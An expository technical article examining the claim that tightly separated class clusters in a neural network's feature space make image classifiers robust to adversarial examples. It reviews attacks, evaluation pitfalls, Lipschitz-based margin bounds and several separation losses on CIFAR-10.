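# Class-Separated Feature Representations and Adversarial Robustness: The Claim, the Tests and the Measures of Cluster Quality

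## Adversarial examples, feature space and the claim about class clusters

An adversarial example is an input with a small change deliberately chosen to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. The input is usually a photograph, and the altered version looks the same to a person but receives a different label from the classifier. Since 2013, researchers have proposed several explanations and many defences. One family of defences trains the classifier so that images of the same class form a tight cluster in the network's internal representation, far from the clusters of other classes. Proponents claim that this makes the classifier harder to fool.

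### A classifier as a feature map plus a simple rule

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and ship. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes 3,072 numbers as input, the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and returns one of the ten labels.

It helps to cut the network in two just before its last layer. Everything up to and including the penultimate layer is the *feature map*, written $\phi$ here. It turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, which one can treat as a point in *feature space* (many papers call it latent space). The last layer then applies a simple rule. For each class $k$ it has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$, and it computes a class score, or *logit*:

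$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, without changing the prediction. Ordinary training lowers the *cross-entropy loss*, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class.

In feature space, the boundary between any two classes is therefore the plane where their logits are equal. Any curvature of the boundary in input space comes from $\phi$. Some classifiers replace the last layer with an even simpler rule, which assigns each image to the nearest *class centre*, a single point that represents the class. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, tried both rules and found they performed equally well.

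A cluster describes where $\phi$ maps images, usually unaltered ones, but an attacker changes the pixels that $\phi$ takes as input.

### How small a change is enough

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes the network give $x + r$ a chosen wrong label, and they found one that was hard to see for every image they tried, in every network they studied. Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while changes chosen for the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%. They pictured adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image almost never hits,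 which is why testing a classifier on noisy images reveals little about them.

Later work mostly fixes a *perturbation budget*, $\epsilon$, in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered input $x'$ that is at most $\epsilon$ away from $x$ and that the classifier gets wrong. For images, the distance is usually the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range.

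The change to each value is tiny, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage. The total change can reach a straight-line distance of about 1.74, more than three times the limit of 0.5 commonly used with that measure. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to this kind of accumulation, which it traces to the largely linear behaviour of networks. If a score is a weighted sum of its inputs, then moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which becomes large with thousands of inputs. This explanation does not involve clusters, so it competes with the cluster explanation, or at least accounts for something the cluster explanation leaves out.

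In a *white-box* test, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its architecture, its weights and how its defence works. Carlini and colleagues take this as the default, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure when its design is public. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is close to zero for an ordinary network. The stored copy of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, dates from about the end of 2020 and lists a normally trained CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% robust accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, found that nearly all the models without robust training fell below 10% under a strong standard attack.

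### PGD and adversarial training

The workhorse attack is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard. It starts from a random point within the budget around the image. It then computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any value that has left the budget:

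$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the clipping. The attack repeats this step ten to a thousand times. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers, even though the loss landscape has many separate peaks. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This was reasonable for the networks they had, but it is much less reliable for a network whose defence interferes with the gradients.

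*Adversarial training* puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where the inner part looks for the worst change to each image and the outer part looks for weights that do well even so. In practice, one runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, updates the weights on the altered images, and starts again with fresh attacks on the next batch. In 2017 this gave 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Of the 98 defended models, published between 2018 and 2024, that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took from RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best has 75.28% robust accuracy and the mean is 53.44%. The method is slow, because every PGD step needs another pass through the network and back. It also costs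 accuracy on unaltered images: on average, Bunzel found, 7.59 percentage points against an ordinary model of the same or a closely related architecture.

### Why the attack matters as much as the number

Nobody can check every possible change to an image. A robust accuracy of 50% means that an attack failed on half the images, either because no adversarial example exists or because the attack didn't find one. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

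Attacks can fail for embarrassingly mundane reasons. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

If the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is almost 1, every other $p_i$ is almost 0, and the whole expression rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the logits by a thousand can cause this, but it changes none of the classifier's decisions and so cannot make it more robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence with almost every entry of its gradient equal to zero. When they divided its logits by a constant, the same PGD attack gave a far more accurate estimate of its robustness. This problem is called *gradient masking*, meaning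 that the gradients become useless to the attacker while the adversarial examples still exist. It is a particular concern for cluster-based training because the logits are weighted sums of the features, so pushing the classes far apart can also widen the gaps between logits.

Croce and Hein's remedy was *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their own step size when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. The classifier is counted as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49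 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a gap of more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. AutoAttack is still a common choice, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes this to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

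Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a *minimal* test. A stronger test is an *adaptive attack*, which someone designs for a particular defence after working out why existing attacks might fail on it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) applied adaptive attacks to thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, although nearly all the original papers had already reported adaptive attacks. One of its methods moves an image's features directly towards another class's cluster, without using the class scores. The attacker picks an ordinary image from the other class, records its features at an inner layer, and alters $x$ until the features of $x$ match them.

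Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, so these attacks take a lot of work and are hard to compare across papers. The usual compromise is to report AutoAttack results and treat them as the minimum scrutiny a defence should face. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, the maintainers also ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, partly so that new defences aren't fitted to AutoAttack.

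### The hypothesis

Mustafa and colleagues state the cluster hypothesis about as strongly as anyone has. The main reason adversarial examples exist, they write, is the "close proximity of different class samples in the learned feature space". (Later in the same paper they are more careful, and say only that the choice of training loss greatly influences adversarial examples, alongside the data and the architecture.)

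Their argument goes like this. Take an image $x$ and consider every point in feature space that an attacker could reach from it within the budget:

$$P_\epsilon(x) = \{\phi(x+\delta) : \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

An attack is easy when the sets of features reachable through permitted changes to a cat image and a dog image overlap. If training keeps the sets of different classes well apart, with the decision boundary between them, no permitted change can move an image into another class. Cross-entropy imposes no explicit margin between classes, so Mustafa and colleagues added the prototype conformity loss, which pulls each image's features towards a learned centre for its class and away from the other centres.

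The hypothesis is appealing because it proposes a single cause that a training loss can act on. The remedy also takes less computation than adversarial training, since it needs no attacks in the training loop, and it barely reduced ordinary accuracy in Mustafa and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results (from 90.80% to 90.45%). Plots of the features also appear to show it working, with ten diffuse groups becoming ten distinct clusters.

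The islands in such a plot show how far apart the class centres are, but the argument also requires the reachable sets to be small. Their size depends on how much $\phi$ stretches a small change in the pixels, and moving the centres apart does not by itself limit that stretching.

### Three different claims

Papers in this area slide between three claims that need quite different evidence.

The boldest claim is that separation alone gives robustness, without adversarial training. Mustafa and colleagues reported 27.2% accuracy under PGD for a network trained this way, at a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255), compared with 0.01% for the same network with ordinary training. Because the baseline is about zero, almost any real gain would be visible. However, testing the claim requires an attack strong enough to rule out gradient masking, and one of the group's models later had only 0.28% accuracy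 under AutoAttack.

A more modest claim is that class separation adds robustness beyond what adversarial training provides. For example, *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (2025) describes overlap between the features of different classes as a significant contributor to vulnerability that standard adversarial training does not explicitly address. Its method finds each adversarial example's nearest neighbours from other classes in feature space and removes the part of the example's features that points along them. High robust accuracy is not evidence for this claim, because adversarial training can produce it alone. Mustafa and colleagues got 46.7% when they combined their loss with PGD training, but Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% two years earlier without any clustering term. Supporting the claim requires training the same network on the same data, with the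 same training and test attacks, with and without the separation term, and showing that the term improves robust accuracy by more than the variation between training runs. The term could also reduce robustness, since Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that had been combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Finally, separation might be a *sign* of robustness, whether or not it causes it. *3D-ANC* (2025), a study of classifiers for three-dimensional point clouds, compared a standard score of cluster quality with average accuracy and found that the two rose together. It concluded that better-separated features substantially enhance robustness. The comparison doesn't establish this, since a training method might improve both the clusters and the robustness without either producing the other. The score could still be useful if it was quick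 to compute on unaltered images and reliably ranked classifiers by robust accuracy. It would then save much of the computation spent on attacks, even if training to raise the score did nothing for robustness. Testing this would require many classifiers from different training methods, including ordinary ones that happen to have excellent clusters, and a strong attack on each.

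## When distance between clusters limits an attack and when it does not

Mustafa and colleagues support their hypothesis with a formal argument, Proposition 2 in their paper. Let $\lambda$ be the furthest that any permitted attack can move an image's features. If images from different classes always have features more than $2\lambda$ apart, then there is a decision boundary that no permitted attack can move an image's features across.

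The argument is valid. Consider a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest known image in feature space. An attack on a known image $x$ leaves its features within $\lambda$ of $\phi(x)$. Every image from another class started more than $2\lambda$ from $\phi(x)$, so it is still more than $\lambda$ away, and the nearest image still has the right label. (The original wording measures $\lambda$ from the centre of the reachable set. The argument then works only if $\phi(x)$ lies at that centre, so it is safer to measure from $\phi(x)$ itself.)

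The proposition guarantees only that a suitable boundary exists. A trained network's boundary may lie elsewhere, for example right next to one of the clusters. The guarantee also applies only to images that meet the condition, which excludes a test image whose features fall between two clusters.

The bigger difficulty is that training with a separation loss on unaltered images controls the margin but not $\lambda$, because the loss does not depend on how far the features move when the pixels change.

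### From feature distance to input distance

One can work out exactly how much this matters for a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class centre. Suppose that the centres are at least $D$ apart and that the features of an image $x$ lie within $r$ of the correct centre. Suppose also that the feature map has *Lipschitz constant* $L$, meaning that it never stretches a change in its input by more than a factor of $L$:

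$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|.$$

An attack that changes the image by $s$ moves the features by at most $Ls$. They are then at most $r + Ls$ from the correct centre and at least $D - r - Ls$ from every other centre. The prediction stays correct as long as the first distance is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

$$s < \frac{D/2 - r}{L}.$$

The right-hand side is a guaranteed minimum for the *input margin*, the size of the smallest change to the image that changes the prediction. The numerator is a guaranteed minimum for the *feature margin*, the distance in feature space from $\phi(x)$ to the nearest decision boundary. Clusters determine the numerator but do not constrain the denominator.

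Some made-up numbers show what follows from this:

| Feature map | $D$ | $r$ | $L$ | Guaranteed input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.04 |
| All features multiplied by 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Same clusters, less stretching | 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Same clusters, more stretching | 10 | 1 | 400 | 0.01 |

Multiplying all the features by ten puts the centres ten times further apart, but it also makes any change to the image move the features ten times further. The classifier makes the same decisions, so a large distance between classes isn't evidence of robustness by itself. Many cluster scores avoid this problem because they use ratios of distances, which don't change with scale.

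Ratios can't distinguish the last two rows, though, because $D$ and $r$ are the same in both, and so is any score computed from them. Yet one guarantee is twenty times the other. If $L$ is measured against the largest change to any pixel value, the guarantees can be compared with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The starting point is then safe at that budget, but the guarantee no longer covers it once $L$ exceeds 127.5.

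### How identical clusters can hide different margins

Two feature maps can agree on every training image and still differ greatly on the inputs in between. For example, suppose each image has a single pixel, with $x = -1$ for images in one class and $x = 1$ for images in the other. Let the class centres in a one-dimensional feature space be $-5$ and $5$, with the decision boundary at 0.

The gradual feature map $\phi(x) = 5x$ puts both classes exactly on their centres and crosses the boundary at $x = 0$, so an attacker has to change either image by 1. A second map stays at $-5$ from $x = -1$ to $x = 0.98$ and then climbs to $5$ at $x = 1$. It also puts both classes exactly on their centres, so a plot of the features would look the same. But it crosses the boundary at $x = 0.99$, so an attacker needs to change an image of the second class by only 0.01. The bound gives the correct change in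 both cases, since $L$ is 5 for the first map and 500 for the second.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If the gradual map instead rose from 5 to 15 between $x = 1$ and $x = 1.01$, its Lipschitz constant would be 1,000 and the guarantee would shrink to 0.005, but the true input margin would still be 1. The extra stretching does no harm because it moves features away from the other class. A large $L$ therefore shrinks the guarantee without proving that an attack exists. Robustness depends on how much the map stretches distances close to an image and towards a boundary, which can be much less than the largest stretching factor anywhere in the input space.

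Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, estimated the stretching close to real images. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they searched within the budget for the altered image that maximised the change in the network's outputs relative to the largest pixel change, then averaged the results. The figures therefore include the last layer as well as $\phi$. A network with ordinary training had an average stretching of 425.71 and 0.00% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. Adversarial training reduced the stretching to 26.23 and raised the accuracy to 43.51%. TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between the outputs for an image and its altered version, had a stretching of 13.05 and an accuracy of 48.58% in its strongest setting.

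This is roughly what one would expect if ordinary training leaves $L$ uncontrolled and adversarial training reduces it. But the stretching isn't enough to predict robustness either. A network whose training penalised large input gradients had a figure of 28.53, almost the same as the 28.01 for TRADES in its weakest setting, yet their accuracies under attack were 21.32% and 43.66%. Their accuracies on unaltered images differed by about four points, far too little to account for the gap. A likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues' figure corresponds to the denominator of the bound, and the two networks may have had quite different margins in the numerator. Like $L$, the figure also grows when someone merely scales up the outputs.

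### Distance between the images themselves

The attacker's budget is a distance between images, so separation between the images of different classes puts a hard limit on attacks. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, lists a large distance between classes among the properties of data that favour robustness, because the attacker then needs a larger change to turn one class into another. The survey also covers methods that learn a representation with high separation, but distances in a representation do not translate directly into the size of an attack.

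Yang and colleagues call a dataset *$r$-separated* if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Here $r$ is a distance between images, not the spread of a cluster. If two images from different classes are exactly $2r$ apart, an attacker with a budget of $r$ can change either one into the image halfway between them. A classifier can give that image only one label, so however it was trained, it must fail on at least one of the two.

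They prove, by contrast, that if the data are $r$-separated, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands every change smaller than $r$. It assigns each input to the class of the nearest image. After a change smaller than $r$, the original image is still less than $r$ away, and images from every other class are still more than $r$ away. The reasoning is the same as in Proposition 2, except that the distances are between images and involve no unknown stretching factor.

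Yang and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 exhaustively for the closest images from different classes, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The closest two training images were 0.212 apart, and the closest test and training images were 0.220 apart. Half of 0.212 is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack budget, so overlap between the classes can't explain why ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have almost no robust accuracy.

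The same measurement limits what clusters can achieve. The closest pair of training images from different classes is 0.212 apart. If both have features within $r$ of their class centres, the feature map has to stretch that distance to at least $D - 2r$, so $L$ is at least $(D - 2r)/0.212$. When this is substituted into the bound for the input margin, $D$ and $r$ cancel, and the guarantee can never exceed 0.106, however far apart training pushes the clusters. With $D = 10$ and $r = 1$, for example, $L$ must be at least about 38, so no feature map could achieve the third row of the table, where $L = 20$, on all the CIFAR-10 training images.

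Yang and colleagues' classifier exists in theory but may be no use in practice, because it needs every image that could ever belong to each class. With a finite training set, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier on pixels. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried one in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* and found that it works badly. Two CIFAR-10 images of the same class can differ by 1.0, the full range of pixel values, so a test image may well lie closer to a training image from the wrong class. The paper lists the classifier's test accuracy as 81.77% on CIFAR-10 and 21.08% on MNIST, but these are almost certainly error rates, because the paper describes the error rate as high and the MNIST digits are far easier to classify.

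Park and colleagues conclude, contrary to Yang and colleagues, that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into the input space. This conclusion is stronger than their experiment supports. The experiment shows only that pixel distance to the nearest training image is a poor guide to the class, and a better classifier could use something else. It does show why gaps between images are not enough for learning a robust classifier, which is a reasonable motive for turning to learned features.

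*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) calculates the lowest error under attack that any classifier could have on two classes. The method pairs images from one class with images from the other. If the two images in a pair are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and every classifier must get at least one of them wrong. The method therefore looks for the pairing with as many of these close pairs as possible. When the two classes are equally common, the lowest possible error is half the share of images that fall in close pairs.

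For CIFAR-10 classes 3 and 5 (cats and dogs in the usual numbering), the lowest possible error was still zero at a budget of 40/255, five times the usual one. This calculation treats the available images as the only cats and dogs that exist. Pydi and Jog therefore also replaced each image with a wide cloud of random variations, with a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes. At a straight-line budget of 3, no classifier could then have an error below 0.25, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Because that budget is six times the common limit of 0.5 and the added noise is heavy, the result does not justify pessimism about ordinary CIFAR-10 tests. It does show how much the earlier finding of zero error depends on using a finite sample.

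### A latent space that belongs to a generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a limit on robustness that applies to any classifier, and the proof doesn't use the classifier's internal features. It assumes that images come from a generator $g$, which turns a list $z$ of $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution into an image $g(z)$. The "latent space" in the proof is the space of these lists, not the classifier's feature space.

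If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L_g$ and no class makes up more than half of the images, then a change of size $2L_g$ can change the classifier's decision for over 80% of images. After normalisation, a typical image has a norm of at least $\sqrt{d-1}$. With $L_g = 1$ and $d = 10{,}001$, a change of 2 is enough for an image with a norm of about 100.

A smooth generator helps the attacker because it maps neighbouring points in its latent space to nearby images, and so places images of different classes close together. Smoothness in a feature map instead helps the defender, because small changes to an image then cause only small changes in its features.

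Fawzi and colleagues also suggest that classifiers are most robust when their decision boundaries are linear in the latent space. This latent space is different from the classifier's feature space, where ordinary networks already have linear boundaries but almost no robustness.

The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues is also about how close the images are. A Lipschitz generator can produce a continuous series of images from a cat to a dog, so there is no gap between the classes. Yang and colleagues may have measured gaps because their sample was limited, or because a smooth generator with many latent dimensions is a poor model of photographs. Fawzi and colleagues take the second possibility seriously, arguing that natural images can't come from such a generator if human vision is robust to small changes.

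### Losses that also limit the stretching

The most favourable case for the cluster hypothesis is a training method that both separates the classes and limits $L$. Such a method would control both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so the guarantee would be real. The established way to limit $L$ is to constrain the layers, for example by capping how much each weight matrix can stretch its input.

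Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2023), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, object that such constraints can make a network less expressive or costly to run. They propose to get the same benefit from a simple addition to the loss. They insert a small linear layer just before the classifier and penalise the squared length of its output $z$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma \|z\|^2,$$

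where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The penalty pulls all the features towards the origin, while the cross-entropy keeps the classes far enough apart to tell them from each other. During training, $\gamma$ grows from 0.01 to a million. Each class ends up very nearly at a single point, and all these points lie at about the same distance from the origin.

The clusters are very tight relative to the distance between them. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli divided each image's distance to the nearest wrong class centre by its distance to the right one. On CIFAR-10 the average ratio was about 299, compared with 1.9 for a baseline with neither the extra layer nor the penalty.

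They prove a narrower result than they claim. Their theorem states that, for a large enough $\gamma$, the features of all *training* images in a class come arbitrarily close to one point. It assumes that the classes are already linearly separable in feature space and that training hasn't yet converged. It doesn't cover altered images.

The Lipschitz claim rests on a separate argument in prose that the network must be Lipschitz because its outputs are a linear function of $z$ and $z$ stays near the origin. This doesn't follow in any useful sense, because a function can stay within narrow limits and still be very steep. The second one-pixel map, for example, stays between $-5$ and $5$ but has $L = 500$. Ordinary trained networks already have a finite Lipschitz constant, so what matters is how large it is compared with the feature margin.

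Sbailò and Ghiringhelli get this relation backwards when they write that the smallest successful perturbation grows with $L$ and shrinks as the margin grows. They also say that both $L$ and the margin are proportional to the distance of the collapsed points from the origin. If so, pulling the points inwards reverses the second row of the table. The margin and $L$ shrink by the same factor, so the guarantee does not change.

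Their experiments look much stronger than their argument. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as if it were linear near the image, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats this until the prediction changes. On CIFAR-10, the attack had to change the image by an average of 0.586 of its norm with the new method and 0.013 with the baseline. That is a factor of 45, although they report more than two orders of magnitude. Adding the linear layer without the penalty left the figure at 0.013, so the penalty seems to be responsible for the gain. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 94.50% to 94.98%. Across all the CIFAR-10 networks they trained, the separation ratio and the DeepFool figure had a correlation of 0.97.

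These numbers seem suspiciously good. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 28 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so 0.586 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of roughly 16, more than thirty times the common limit of 0.5. If they are right, a network trained without attacks withstands, on average, changes that anyone could see.

DeepFool finds a change that alters the predicted class, but not necessarily the smallest one, so its average can only overstate the true input margin. The overstatement may be especially large when clusters have collapsed. Suppose that $\phi$ is nearly flat around each image and steep a little further out. The gradient at the image is then tiny, so a linear estimate puts the boundary much too far away. DeepFool takes a very large step, lands in another class and records the whole step as the change it needed, even if a small step in the same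 direction would have been enough.

This may not have happened in Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's networks. One could check with an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack, or by comparing Yang and colleagues' estimate of the stretching with the margin between the outputs. With DeepFool alone, we can't tell from the correlation of 0.97 whether a network is hard to fool or is flat around the images and therefore hard for DeepFool to measure.

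## Losses that separate classes without training on attacks

Most separation losses act only on the clusters, either by adding a term to cross-entropy or by replacing it. They do not control how much the feature map amplifies a change in the pixels. Papers from 2019 and 2020 reported about 30% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two such losses without adversarial training. Stronger attacks published in 2020 reduced both figures to almost zero.

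### What cross-entropy leaves open

Cross-entropy depends on the features only through the differences between logits. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit $m$ higher than the other nine, which are all equal. The loss is then $\log(1 + 9e^{-m})$, which is about 2.3 at $m = 0$, 0.06 at $m = 5$ and 0.0004 at $m = 10$. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers it, but the reductions soon become tiny.

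The loss has no term for where the features lie or how far they spread within a class. With two classes, all the points with the same loss lie on a plane parallel to the decision boundary, and an image's features can slide any distance along that plane at no cost. Two cat photographs can therefore have almost no loss and very different features. (This doesn't stop clusters from forming during training. It only means that the loss doesn't explicitly favour them.)

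Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, show this by rewriting the last layer as a rule about distances. Apart from a term that is the same for every class, the logit of class $k$ equals

$$-\Big\|\phi(x) - \frac{w_k}{2}\Big\|^2 + b_k + \frac{\|w_k\|^2}{4}.$$

So half of each weight vector acts as a class centre, and the remaining terms add more to some classes' values than to others'. Softmax uses only the differences between these values. If there are two classes and the remaining terms are equal for both, an image with squared distances of 1,000 to the right centre and 1,010 to the wrong one has the same loss as one with squared distances of 0 and 10.

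### Centre loss

An early remedy is the *centre loss*, which Wen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* (2016). It penalises the squared distance between an image's features and the centre $c_y$ of the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centre}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\phi(x) - c_y\|^2.$$

During training, if a batch contains $n$ images of a class, the centre of that class moves a fraction $\alpha n/(n+1)$ of the way to the mean of those images' features, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate.

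If this loss is used alone, the network can minimise it by mapping every image and every centre to zero, which does not separate the classes. Practitioners therefore minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{centre}}$, where cross-entropy keeps the classes apart and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the centre loss pulls each class together.

The centre loss, which wasn't designed as a defence, seems to add little robustness. Pang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with it and attacked the network with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 4.3%, compared with 3.6% for a network trained with cross-entropy alone.

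### Prototype conformity loss

Mustafa and colleagues started from the centre loss and added terms that push. For an image of class $y$, with $k$ classes in total, their prototype conformity loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PC}} = \|\phi(x) - c_y\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\Big(\|\phi(x) - c_j\| + \|c_y - c_j\|\Big).$$

Minimising the distance $\|\phi(x) - c_y\|$ pulls the features towards the right centre. The distances $\|\phi(x) - c_j\|$ have a minus sign, so moving the features away from the wrong centres lowers the loss. The distances $\|c_y - c_j\|$ push the centres apart and don't depend on the image. Training minimises the sum of this loss and cross-entropy, adjusting the centres along with the network's weights.

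The loss has no minimum. Suppose training has gone perfectly, so that all the features sit exactly on their centres, and every pair of centres is $D$ apart. The pull is then zero, each wrong centre contributes $D + D$, and the loss for every image is $-2D$. Multiplying all the features and centres by a thousand lowers the loss to $-2{,}000D$ but changes neither the decisions nor the input margin. Something other than the loss therefore has to stop the features and centres from growing, even if it is only the end of training.

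A loss can avoid this by pushing features apart only up to a set distance. The *contrastive loss*, for example, pulls together the features of two images from the same class, and pushes apart those of two images from different classes only until they are a fixed margin apart. In *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, a longer journal version of the same work, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues compared their loss with the contrastive loss, the centre loss and a related loss on triplets of images. They report that all four improve strongly on cross-entropy and that their own does best. This result is more favourable to the centre loss than Pang and colleagues' figures are, perhaps because Mustafa and colleagues applied each loss at several depths of the network.

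The journal version also squares all the distances in the prototype conformity loss. This looks like a detail, but it changes what the loss does. Write $\bar{c}$ for the average of the wrong centres. The squared length of $\phi(x)$ appears once in the pull and once, with the opposite sign, in the averaged push, so it cancels:

$$\|\phi(x) - c_y\|^2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\|\phi(x) - c_j\|^2 = -2\,\phi(x)\cdot(c_y - \bar{c}) + \text{terms without } \phi(x).$$

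This leaves a constant push in the direction from $\bar{c}$ to $c_y$, so features that reach the right centre keep going. With the unsquared distances of the original paper, the features do settle. If ten centres are equally spaced, the combined push from the wrong centres near the right one is only about three quarters as strong as the pull towards the right one. The squared version's tight clusters must come from some other part of the training, such as the movement of the centres.

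Mustafa and colleagues applied the loss at three depths of a 110-layer network. Small side branches take the activations at each depth, sometimes reduce them to a shorter list of numbers, and compare the result with that depth's own set of centres. They first trained the network for 200 passes through the data with cross-entropy alone, then for another 300 with the combined loss.

In Mustafa and colleagues' tests, accuracy under attack depended heavily on which layers the loss was applied to. Under their PGD attack at a budget of 0.03, accuracy was 0.01% with the loss on the earliest layers only, 13.56% with it on the last hidden layer only, and 27.23% with it at all three depths. Applying the loss to only the earliest layers also reduced ordinary accuracy to 74.30%, from 90.80% without the loss. They say this is because early layers can't yet separate the classes. The ranking may be unreliable,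 though, because it comes from the same attack that made the full method look much more robust than it was.

### Fixed centres: the MMC loss

Pang and colleagues took a simpler route with the *Max-Mahalanobis centre* loss, or MMC. They choose the centres $\mu_k$ before training, never move them, and drop cross-entropy altogether:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\phi(x) - \mu_y\|^2.$$

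This loss has the same formula as the centre loss, but its centres are fixed, so the network can't minimise it by mapping every input to one point. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when each input's features equal the centre of its class, so the network can't keep lowering the loss by making the features larger.

All the centres lie at the same distance $C$ from the origin, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Two centres are the ends of a line segment, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The squared distance between any two of $k$ centres is $2C^2k/(k-1)$. Pang and colleagues used $C = 10$, so the squared distance between any two of the ten CIFAR-10 centres is about 222, and the distance is about 14.9.

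This is about as good as clusters can get, but the MMC loss does not limit how much the network stretches changes in the input. Even if every image's features lay exactly on the right centre, the feature margin would be 7.45, and the network's Lipschitz constant would have to stay below about 238 to guarantee robustness at 8/255.

Pang and colleagues argue for the loss using *sample density*, the number of training images whose features fall in a small region, divided by the region's volume. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that a robust classifier needs much more training data than an ordinary one. Pang and colleagues reason that if the features of a class are packed tightly, each image has many neighbours, so there might be enough data locally to learn a robust classifier.

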